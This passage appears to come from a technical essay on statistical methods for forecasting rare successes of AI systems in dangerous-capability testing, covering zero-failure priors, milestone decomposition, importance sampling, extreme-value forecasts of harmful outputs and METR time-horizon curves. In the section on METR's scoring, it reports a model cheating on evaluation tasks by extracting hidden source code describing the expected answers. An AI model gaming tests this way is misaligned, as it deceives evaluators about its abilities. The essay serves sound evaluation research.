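Neither extreme is easy to defend. The uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the system succeeds more often than not, which makes little sense for a task that testers chose because it is hard. A rate of exactly zero is also a strong assumption, because a language model usually gives some tiny probability to almost any text. But an attack may be impossible if the vulnerability it needs does not exist, and over a few thousand attempts a rate of one in a trillion is practically the same as zero. Some weight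 at or near zero is therefore reasonable, but ten failures are little help in deciding how much. With 10% of the prior on zero instead of half, the chance of a success in the next 100 attempts is 41%, and with 90% on zero it is 0.9%.

The result also depends on the shape of the rest of the prior. Suppose that results on other tasks suggest Beta(0.5, 9.5). Used alone, this prior gives a 60% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts after ten failures. With half the weight on zero and half on Beta(0.5, 9.5), the chance is 24%, about three times the 7.5% in the table. The chance is higher because a system would fail its first ten attempts 69% of the time under Beta(0.5, 9.5), which makes ten failures much weaker evidence that the task is impossible than they would be if every nonzero rate were equally likely. The low figure of 7.5% therefore depends on assuming that if the system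 can do the task at all, it can probably do it often.

### Stating only part of a prior

Engineers who certify safety software have a similar problem, since they want to estimate the chance of a future failure from a long record without any. A software failure corresponds to a successful attack in a misuse forecast. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor specifies only the features of the prior that the evidence supports, applies Bayes' rule to every prior with those features, and reports the worst result.

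Suppose a tester is willing to put half the weight on a rate of zero but says nothing about the other half. After ten failures, the worst case puts all the remaining weight on a single rate, x, and the chance of at least one success in the next k attempts is

[(1 − x)^10 − (1 − x)^(10 + k)] / [1 + (1 − x)^10].

For k = 100, this probability is largest, at 40%, when x is about 3%. If x were much higher, ten attempts would probably have included a success, and if it were much lower, a hundred attempts would probably all fail. So a tester who thinks there is a 50% chance that the task is impossible cannot justify 7.5% without also saying which success rates are likely if it is possible.

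The worst case falls from 40% to 28% if the tester adds that, if success is possible at all, there is a 90% probability that the rate is above 10%. The uniform prior is consistent with that statement, and the worst case approaches 7.5% as the tester specifies more details of that prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* describes the same convergence for beta priors.

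The method's weakness is that no tester believes the rate is either exactly 0 or exactly 3%, as the worst case assumes. The worst-case rate also depends on the question, dropping to about 0.5% for a thousand further attempts, so the worst cases for different campaigns do not reflect a single consistent belief. The method is more useful for checking a forecast than for making one, because it shows how much a low forecast depends on unjustified details of the prior.

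Two extensions matter for AI tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that test results are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply ideas from software reliability to language models, and define reliability as the probability of no failure over a stated number of future tasks, in the mix that users will bring. Under that definition, a tester who finds no failures on a benchmark still has to show that attackers would choose similar tasks.

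### Dividing the task into milestones

A count of 0 of 10 is the same whether the system failed at the first step every time or always got stuck just before the end. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use this missing information in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divided a task into milestones, started the system from a prepared state at the beginning of each one, and multiplied the success rates:

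P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(milestone 3, given 2) × …

If a task has three milestones, each with a 10% success rate, the system completes the whole task on average once in a thousand attempts, and a hundred complete attempts have a 90% chance of producing no success. A hundred runs at each milestone would produce about ten successes at each. Multiplying the three measured rates would then estimate the success rate for the whole task with a standard error of about half the true value, which is rough but far more informative than a count of zero.

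In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) confirmed that milestones make the estimate less noisy, but found that they also make it too low. They gave ten multi-step tasks to OpenAI's GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, with 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone. The true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on seven of the ten tasks when they judged complete runs by the final answer alone, and on one task when they counted a complete run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order.

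The error arose because the systems sometimes reached the answer by another route. A person can fill in a crossword or fix several bugs in any order, but the milestone estimate counts only the prescribed sequence. Højmark and colleagues expect a larger error on realistic tasks, because the ones they chose were highly sequential, which favoured the method.

This early work used models that developers have long since replaced, and its 100 complete runs per task were too few to check the method at rates far below 1%. But the fault lies in the method, and newer models may well make it worse by finding more ways around the milestones. In a safety test, an estimate that is too low is also more dangerous than one that is too high.

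### Forty failures and two very different limits

Sometimes a system fails at every milestone as well. On Phuong and colleagues' four-milestone task "Implement paper", two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten runs at each milestone. With a separate uniform prior for each milestone, the mean estimate of the success rate on the whole task is (1/12)^4, or about one in 21,000. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit below one in 2,700, at 97.5% probability. Ten failed attempts at the whole task give an upper limit of 31% at the same level of confidence. Most of the difference comes from multiplying four unknown rates, which is justified only if the system has to pass all four milestones and the milestones are independent.

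That limit applies to one complete attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what the same record implies about a long campaign. They call a record with no successes a *clean sheet* and show that its value depends on what an attacker loses after a failure. Their budgets count tries at single milestones, not complete attempts at the task.

The first step is to find which success rates are compatible with the record. If all four milestones have the same rate p, the probability of forty failures is (1 − p)^40, which falls to 2.5% when p is 8.8%. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000.

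If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, completing the task requires four successes in a row. Such a run could start at any of B − 3 points in a campaign of B tries, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × p^4. This stays below 1% for up to 169 tries. A more exact computer proof raises that limit to 185 tries.

If the attacker keeps all progress, any four successes complete the task, however many failures come between them. At a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten tries and 1.2% in eleven, so the same forty failures support a 1% limit on the risk for only ten tries. Over 100 tries, the same results support a limit of about 0.6% if each failure erases progress, but are compatible with a 98% chance of completing the task if the attacker keeps it.

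Real attacks fall between the case where every failure erases all progress and the case where none does. An intruder who controls one machine usually still controls it after failing to reach the next, unless the defenders notice and lock them out. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cover tasks with checkpoints that save progress at some milestones. The amount of testing needed depends heavily on how much progress a failure erases. To limit the risk to one in 10,000 over a million tries, a tester needs about 1,200 failures if every failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if none does.

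Even when no attempt has succeeded, these limits hold only if the attacker cannot skip or bypass any milestone, an assumption that failed for Højmark and colleagues. The chance of success on each try must also never exceed the chance in the test, whatever happened earlier in the campaign, so the limits do not apply to an attacker who learns from failures.

It also rules out a hidden common cause, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show with a counterexample. Suppose a task has two milestones, and every try in a campaign succeeds or fails depending on one hidden fact, such as whether the network's owner left a master password unchanged. If the fact is favourable in 10% of campaigns, tests that start afresh each time show a 10% success rate at each milestone. An attacker with two tries who keeps all progress then seems to have a 1% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 10%. This is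 another form of the state-of-knowledge correlation from reactor safety.

Testers who cannot rule out such causes lose nearly all the benefit of milestones. Forty failures at single milestones then provide no more evidence than forty failed attempts at the whole task, which put an upper bound of about 9% on the success rate of a single attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues credit the underlying result to Bishop and Povyakalo, who proved it for software components in 2020.

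The certificate also depends on the prepared states resembling those an attacker would reach. A tester might start the system in a tidy folder with all the files from the previous step, while in a real campaign it would arrive there with a long history and half-finished work, and might do better or worse. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that their test does not check this resemblance. When no attempt has succeeded, it would be hard to check, because a system that never passes the first milestone doesn't produce a natural starting point for the second.

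### Help from an expert and help from an altered model

When a system made no progress at a milestone, Phuong and colleagues measured how much help it needed. The model wrote several possible next actions, the testers ranked them from most to least probable according to the model, and an expert chose the first one that would make progress. If this was number i in the list, they charged the model log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is the same as multiplying its estimated success rate by

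1 / (i(i + 1)).

The factors are 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an endless list they add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities. But they have little to do with how often the model would choose a good action by itself. Even if every action the model suggests is good, the estimate halves each time the expert picks the first one. After ten such steps the estimated success rate is one in 1,024, although the model would have succeeded nearly every time.

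On their ten tasks, Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were always too low and had little relation to the true success rates. A constant correction would not fix them, because adding easy steps to a task lowers its estimated success rate without making the task harder.

Statisticians have a sound version of the same idea, called *importance sampling*. They draw samples from a process that produces the rare event more often, and give each sample a weight equal to its probability under the original process divided by its probability under the new one. To estimate the probability of the event, they add up the weights of the samples in which it happened and divide by the total number of samples.

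Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply this to language models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They change a copy of the model so that it produces the rare output more readily, sample from the copy, and use the weights to estimate how likely the original is to produce that output. The weights are exact because both models assign a known probability to every text.

Suppose the original produces some output once in a million runs and the copy produces it in half of its runs. Ideally, each of the copy's runs that produces the output has a weight of two in a million. A thousand runs of the copy then give an estimate of the original's rate with a standard error of about 3% of that rate. Sampling directly from the original would take a billion runs to reach the same precision.

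The method goes wrong if the copy's runs include only some of the ways the event can happen. Suppose the original reaches the output by two equally likely routes, and the copy uses the first half the time but the second only once in a billion runs. A thousand runs will almost certainly include only the first route, so the estimate will be half the true value and its estimated error will be misleadingly small. The method is still right on average, because a run by the second route would have a weight of 500 and raise the estimate to about 50%. But a tester who uses the method once will almost never see such a run.

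Yang and colleagues built in safeguards against this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove from the observed weights that no route is missing. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, mostly whether a given word would appear in a short text. They chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. For the simplest events, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. On the smaller model, for events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates were on average within about a factor of 16 of the true probability.

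An error by a factor of 16 is small next to the difference between a rate of one in a billion and a limit of 26%. However, the two models in these tests had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and the texts were at most 50 tokens long. An agent that attacks a network produces millions of tokens, and small differences between the original and the copy multiply over that length, which makes the weights much harder to control.

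### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Importance sampling estimates the rate for one prompt. A developer with millions of users also needs to know whether any user's prompt will produce a harmful answer, even if none of a few hundred test prompts did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, proposes a way to forecast this.

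One method starts from each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. If the behaviour consists of one specific text, a tester can calculate this from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the text to appear. The calculation can distinguish a prompt with a probability of one in a million from one with a probability of one in a trillion, although both would almost certainly show zero successes in a hundred samples.

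The risk lies mostly in the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues study how that extreme grows with the number of prompts. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share becomes a straight line at high scores:

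log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Only one prompt in n exceeds the score ψ at which S(ψ) = 1/n. That score equals −(log n + b)/a, so it increases linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

Results that look harmless can lead to a worrying forecast. Suppose the highest probability, p, is typically one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the highest probability is about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

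To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and measured the probability that the model would respond to each prompt with a fixed text containing harmful information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts. The new method underestimated the probability 34% of the time and the simpler method 72% of the time, so the new method's errors were more often on the cautious side.

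The method's forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. That is a serious weakness in a method meant to detect rare disasters. Ten scores are also few points for fitting a line, and Jones and colleagues do not provide uncertainty ranges for their forecasts.

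The researchers also tried a more realistic measure on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half. In a separate test using multiple-choice questions about behaviors such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

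All these tests assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues say that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model's answers, a case the paper did not study. The method is therefore better suited for forecasting accidents among ordinary users than for forecasting a determined attacker's success. It would also need changes for an agent's task, where success depends on how a network responds and no single text counts as the successful answer.

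Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to about three orders of magnitude larger than the test sets. They think the method could extend to billions of prompts, which they say would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as far as they checked, and the forecast is right only if the line stays straight over that whole range.

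## Whether the shape of a fitted curve can be trusted beyond the data

Several formulas will usually fit the measured part of a success-versus-effort curve about equally well, but their predictions can differ by a factor of a hundred at the budgets an attacker might use.

### A slow term that small tests miss

Kazdan and colleagues illustrate their warning about fits at small k with a formula. Suppose that the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is

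1 − pass@k = A/k^α + B/k^β,

where A is much larger than B, and α is larger than β. The first term shrinks faster, so at large k almost all the remaining failures come from the second. The table uses A = 9, α = 1, B = 0.01 and β = 0.1.

| Attempts | First term | Second term | Tasks unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0% | 0.63% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.90% | 0.50% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 0.49% |
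| 1,000,000 | 0.0009% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

After 100 attempts per task, the slow term accounts for a fifteenth of the failures, and the curve looks like a single power law. A straight line through the values at 50 and 100 attempts on logarithmic axes predicts that 0.12% of tasks will be unsolved after 10,000 attempts, a quarter of the true figure. For a million attempts, its prediction is about 170 times too low. The slow term could come from about one task in a hundred, if those tasks have success rates much closer to zero than the rest.

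The unsolved share can also fall faster than the fitted line. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that if the density of success rates vanishes as quickly as exp(−c/p^a) near zero, for positive c and a, the unsolved share eventually falls faster than any power of k. In that case, a power law fitted at small k would tend to understate what an attacker could achieve.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that testing more tasks does not show which case applies. If a tester makes n attempts at each task, the chance of any given number of successes is a polynomial of degree n in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The results therefore determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n across tasks, but not the averages of higher powers. Pass@k for k above n depends on those higher powers too. Except in special cases, two sets of tasks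 can therefore give identical results at n attempts but different results at k, however many tasks the tester tries.

Singh and Singh measured this gap using public records of 10,000 attempts per problem by two of Meta's Llama 3 models. They asked what a tester with unlimited problems of the same kind could learn about success within 1,000 attempts per problem from 16 or 64 attempts at each.

| Problems and model | Unsolved after 16 attempts | Unsolved after 1,000: range allowed by 16 attempts | Range allowed by 64 attempts | Full record |
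|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 33% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3 70B | 19% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% | 3.1% |
| School mathematics, Llama 3 70B | 0.8% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| Programming contests, Llama 3 70B | 84% | 50% to 78% | 71% | 71% |

In the second row, the highest value compatible with 16 attempts is about 2,600 times the lowest. The narrow ranges for 64 attempts cannot be achieved in practice, because they assume that the tester knows the exact frequency of every count. Singh and Singh needed arithmetic with more than 50 digits to calculate some of these ranges, and no real test measures frequencies that precisely.

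Choosing a formula for the curve removes the ambiguity, but its predictions can still be wrong. Singh and Singh fitted the beta-binomial model to the expected results of 64 attempts. For competition mathematics, the model overstated the unsolved share by about 30% to 40%. For school mathematics, it predicted an unsolved share of 0.001%, whereas the recorded results suggest about 0.2%. One of the 127 school problems had a success rate of 13 in 10,000, while all the others were above 20%. A smooth beta distribution that fits the 126 easy problems gives almost no probability to one that hard.

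### Ceilings below 100%

If β is zero in the two-term formula, the second term never shrinks and the curve levels off below 100%. The curve levels off this way whenever some tasks are impossible with the method in use. A tester can't see this ceiling until the curve begins to bend.

Suppose every task in one set has a success rate of 0.1%. In another set, 40% of tasks have a rate of 0.25% and the rest are impossible. After 20 attempts per task, the system has solved 2.0% of both sets. After 100, it has solved 9.5% of the first and 8.9% of the second, a difference that chance could easily produce even with 1,000 tasks. The number of tasks solved at least twice, about 5 and 11 out of 1,000, is better evidence of which set is which, but still weak. After 2,000 attempts per task, the system has solved 86% of the first set and 40% of the second.

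Even very long records can leave the curve's shape beyond the data uncertain. In the programming record, 87 of the 140 problems had no success in 10,000 attempts. The curve may level off at 38%, or it may keep rising slowly as the system solves problems with success rates of one in a million.

Curves of progress during training have the same problem. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) fits curves with ceilings to how many steps ahead language models learn to reason. The data put a firm lower bound on each ceiling, because it can't be below what the model has already reached. But they poorly determined the upper bound for the two models furthest from levelling off.

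### METR's curve for task length

The best-documented test of rival curves comes from METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its horizontal axis shows task length, the time a skilled person needs for the task, rather than effort, and the AI system's budget does not increase along the curve. The problem of choosing a formula is the same, however, and other analysts have fitted their own curves because METR published its data.

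METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR runs each model several times on 228 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a logistic curve:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope for the original tasks is about 0.6 per doubling of task length, which makes β about 0.87 and the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

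Because h and β determine the whole curve, results on long tasks affect the estimate for shorter ones. *How to game the METR plot* gives an example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes, because it solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours and this lowered the whole curve.

Two rival curves come from survival analysis, which treats a failure partway through a task like a death. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of the task, the chance of success halves with each additional h. A Weibull curve lets that risk change:

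p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

When κ is below 1, the risk declines as the task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped his earlier assumption that the risk is constant, after Gus Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model he fitted, typically around 0.6. The table compares curves with the same 50% horizon.

| Curve | A hundredth of the horizon | A tenth | At the horizon | Ten times | A hundred times |
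|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, slope 0.6 per doubling | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 1.8% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 96% | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |
| Constant risk | 99% | 93% | 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

For tasks a hundred times as long as the horizon, the logistic curve gives a chance of success about a thousand times the Weibull's. The curves also differ at very high success rates, and in Hamilton's fits the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. The logistic fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data. He concludes that the data are not enough to choose between them.

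Finding out whether the fitted shape holds beyond the data would take a much better test. One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors estimates, in a note for METR, that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

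### How far the choice of curve moved one estimate

In March 2026 METR tested how much its modeling choices affected the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time, about 12 hours. The alternatives included the Weibull, a curve with much thicker tails, a logistic with a ceiling of 99.5%, and several smoothing methods that assume no particular formula. Estimates of the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, and estimates of the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Other models' estimates generally varied less. Opus 4.6's horizon was the closest to the length of METR's longest tasks, none of which exceeded 30 hours.

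The estimate for long tasks also depended on occasional failures at very short ones. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

This happens because the logistic predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. The fitting method penalizes each failure by the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it, so a failure with a predicted chance of 0.1% gets ten times the penalty of one with a chance of 50%. Minimizing the total penalty produces a shallower curve, which falls more slowly on long tasks and crosses 50% later. Removing the short failures made the curve steeper, so the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

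METR judges that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Resampling the tasks often moves a 50% horizon by a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. Other models' 50% horizons generally moved by only 5% to 10%.

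Earlier in 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, only 5 had been completed by people under timed conditions, and METR used estimated times for the rest. The longest tasks, which matter most for extending the curve, therefore have the least reliable positions on the horizontal axis.

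METR also left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and compared how well the curves predicted results on the missing family. A logistic with one slope shared by all models had the lowest error on both measures. Fitting a separate slope for each model captured more noise than real differences between models.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) kept the common slope but replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models. Two versions of this approach had lower average errors than the common-slope logistic on all 12 scores calculated for left-out tasks. The flexible curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes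 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

So the logistic curve had the wrong shape in the middle of the data, where there were many tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the present pattern to continue for tasks longer than today's, and they think another flat or steep stretch is quite plausible.

A fitted curve's errors can also show that its shape is wrong. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec found that the logistic's errors were correlated between models and between tasks, which would not happen if they were due only to independent chance. A different formula he tried, which splits a task into steps that must all succeed, removed the correlation between models but not the one between tasks.

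### Growth over time, and tasks of the same length

Forecasters also extend METR's results into the future, which requires a second curve for how ability grows with a model's release date. Jonas Moss reanalysed the data in 2026 with a Bayesian version of a method from educational testing, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task. He tried four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, each with an average squared error of 0.067. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three always do eventually.

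The METR note on limitations gives a similar example from the AI Futures timelines model. One parameter, which controls how quickly the growth of time horizons speeds up, can move the predicted date of the first fully automated AI programmer from 2028 to 2050.

Moss also found that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. In his model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult as an average task 4.7 times as long. METR reports a similar spread for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 solved about a third of these tasks on every attempt, about a third on none, and the rest on some.

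This spread makes "80% success" ambiguous. Suppose a model's success rates on five tasks of the same length are 99%, 97%, 90%, 60% and 20%. It succeeds 90% of the time on the typical (median) task but only 73% of the time on a task chosen at random. That length is therefore within the model's 80% horizon if the horizon is defined by the typical task, but beyond it if defined by a random one. By Jensen's inequality, the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. At 50%, the two definitions agree in Moss's model because the effects of harder and easier tasks cancel.

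In Moss's results, the two 80% horizons differed by about a factor of ten, and by more for some models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated 21 minutes for a typical task and less than one minute for a random task. METR's original figure was about 15 minutes. Someone who plans to give a model many different tasks needs the random-task horizon, because nobody can tell beforehand which tasks will be unusually hard.

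A statistician who does some work with METR agreed with Moss's random-task definition but got different numbers. Using that definition, the statistician's Bayesian model gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's standard ones. The results probably differ from Moss's because Moss included tasks whose lengths people had only estimated. If someone labels a four-hour task as one hour, the task will seem unusually hard for its length. The statistician handled those tasks separately and calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed.

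METR's later measurements partly support this explanation. METR found that 80% of estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. For tasks that nobody had timed, an error of that size would account for nearly half of the variance Moss found. The remaining variance is too large to ignore, so the gap between typical and random tasks probably remains, but is smaller than a factor of ten.

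### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

All these comparisons take the scores as given. METR (2026) showed in June that a scoring decision can matter more than the choice of curve or tasks. It was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

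| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the estimates from the curves METR tried for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of 1.5. Discarding the attempts also makes the choice of curve more important, because it leaves several of the long tasks without data and the fit has to extrapolate over task lengths that the data previously covered. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours and did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

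The usual rule counts every attempt in which the model cheated as a failure. This is a cautious measure of what the model has demonstrated, but it can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Finding out requires running the task again with the loophole closed.

### What analysts can do about an unknown shape

Analysts usually choose between curves by checking how well each predicts data left out of the fit, but the result depends on which data they leave out. Leaving out random families of tasks mostly tests how well a curve predicts values between other measurements. A better test for extending the curve is to leave out the data at its far end, fit the rest, and see which formula best predicts the missing part.

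Such tests have had mixed results. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) fitted curves to the growth of a toy system that discovers equations. A curve that levels off fitted the early data better, but a plain power law predicted the later data better in all five runs. In one run, the power law's typical error was 23, compared with 504 for the curve that levels off. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) tested two formulas for predicting the accuracy of language models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as any model in the fit. Both formulas had average errors below 3 percentage points. Neither result concerns effort on a task, but the first shows that the curve that best fits the existing data can predict later data poorly, and the second shows that the choice of formula sometimes matters little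 over a modest distance beyond the data.

Analysts can also average the rival forecasts, giving each formula a weight:

forecast = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₘFₘ,

where the weights add up to one. With equal weights, the three curves for task length give a 6% chance of success at ten times the horizon. This is better than picking one curve and ignoring the others, but the weights are hard to justify. They usually come from how well each curve fits the existing data, where the curves hardly differ. The fit scores of Moss's four growth shapes differed by up to 6 points on a logarithmic scale. Read literally, that would favour the best shape over the worst by about 400 to 1. Moss treated them as equally good, and when he added older models to the data, the largest difference was only about 3 points, or 20 to 1.

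Averaging also gives no weight to a formula that nobody listed. None of the three curves for task length has a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so an average of them can't have one either. An analyst can reserve some weight for unlisted shapes, but then has to decide what those shapes predict.

For repeated attempts, Singh and Singh give a bound that doesn't assume a formula for the curve. If a share q of tasks is unsolved after n attempts, the share unsolved after a larger number k lies between q^(k/n) and q. The lower limit applies when all tasks are equally hard, and the upper limit when the unsolved tasks are impossible. Suppose 30% of tasks are unsolved after 100 attempts, and the listed formulas predict an average of 5% after 1,000. The bound then runs from nearly zero to 30%. If unlisted shapes get 20% of the weight, the forecast ranges from 4% to 10%.

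Smoothing methods avoid choosing a formula within the range of the data. They could have revealed the flat stretch in METR's results, but they help little beyond that range. A moving average stops at the last point. The kind of spline that Nguyen and Fithian used continues as a straight line, which is itself a choice of shape. Smoothing can also be unstable near the edge of the data. When METR added noise to the task lengths, one smoothed curve sometimes never crossed 50%, which left Opus 4.6 without a 50% horizon.

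Singh and Singh recommend reporting three results separately: what the test measured directly, the range of values compatible with it, and any forecast that depends on a formula. They also recommend reporting how well that formula predicted data left out of the fit. Readers can then see how much of the forecast comes from the formula. The range may be too wide to guide a decision, but narrowing it would require an assumption that the test did not check.

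Measuring further out is the most reliable remedy, and it is easier for effort than for task length. Extending METR's curve requires writing longer tasks and paying people to complete them, whereas a tester can extend a success-versus-effort curve by having the system put more effort into a few existing tasks. For the two sets of tasks with and without a ceiling, 100 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would leave it unclear whether there was a ceiling. With 2,000 attempts at each of 20 tasks, the system would solve about 17 if there were no ceiling and about 8 if there were one. That takes 40,000 attempts instead of 100,000, or fewer if the tester stops working on each task after the first success.

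## How to put a prior on elicitation gains not yet seen

A tester can measure how a system performs with more effort, but can't test it with a prompt, tool or training recipe that doesn't exist yet. A developer who releases a model's weights today still has to judge what other people will be able to do with them next year, which requires some estimate of future elicitation gains.

### A future method as a shift of the curve

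A simple model treats a new method as if it multiplied the effort. The success-versus-effort curve becomes

success = σ(a + b(log₁₀ effort + g)),

where the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability. The number a sets the height of today's curve, and b is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in effort. The unknown g is the gain from the new method in powers of ten, with g = 0 for today's method. If g is 1, an attacker gets from one dollar what would otherwise take ten, and the whole curve moves one power of ten to the left.

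*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to training by defining software progress as a leftward shift of the curve relating computing power to capability.

Suppose today's method succeeds 5% of the time at the budget an attacker is likely to have, and b is 1.5, so each tenfold increase in effort multiplies the odds of success by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The forecaster's prior for g is normal, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. This puts 90% of the probability on a gain equivalent to multiplying effort by between 1.5 and 66.

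A success rate of 5% has log-odds of −2.94. Adding 1.5g gives a normal distribution with a mean of −1.44 and a standard deviation of 0.75, and its middle 90% runs from −2.68 to −0.21. As probabilities, the median is 19% and the range is about 6% to 45%. Averaging the success rate over the whole distribution, which is known as *folding*, gives about 21%.

Running today's method more times barely changes this range. The table uses an assumed success rate of 5% for the runs and combines their sampling error with the spread from g.

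| Runs of today's method | 90% range for today's method | 90% range with the future method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4% to 10% | 5% to 50% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% to 6.3% | 6% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 4.7% to 5.4% | 6% to 45% |
| Unlimited | exactly 5% | 6% to 45% |

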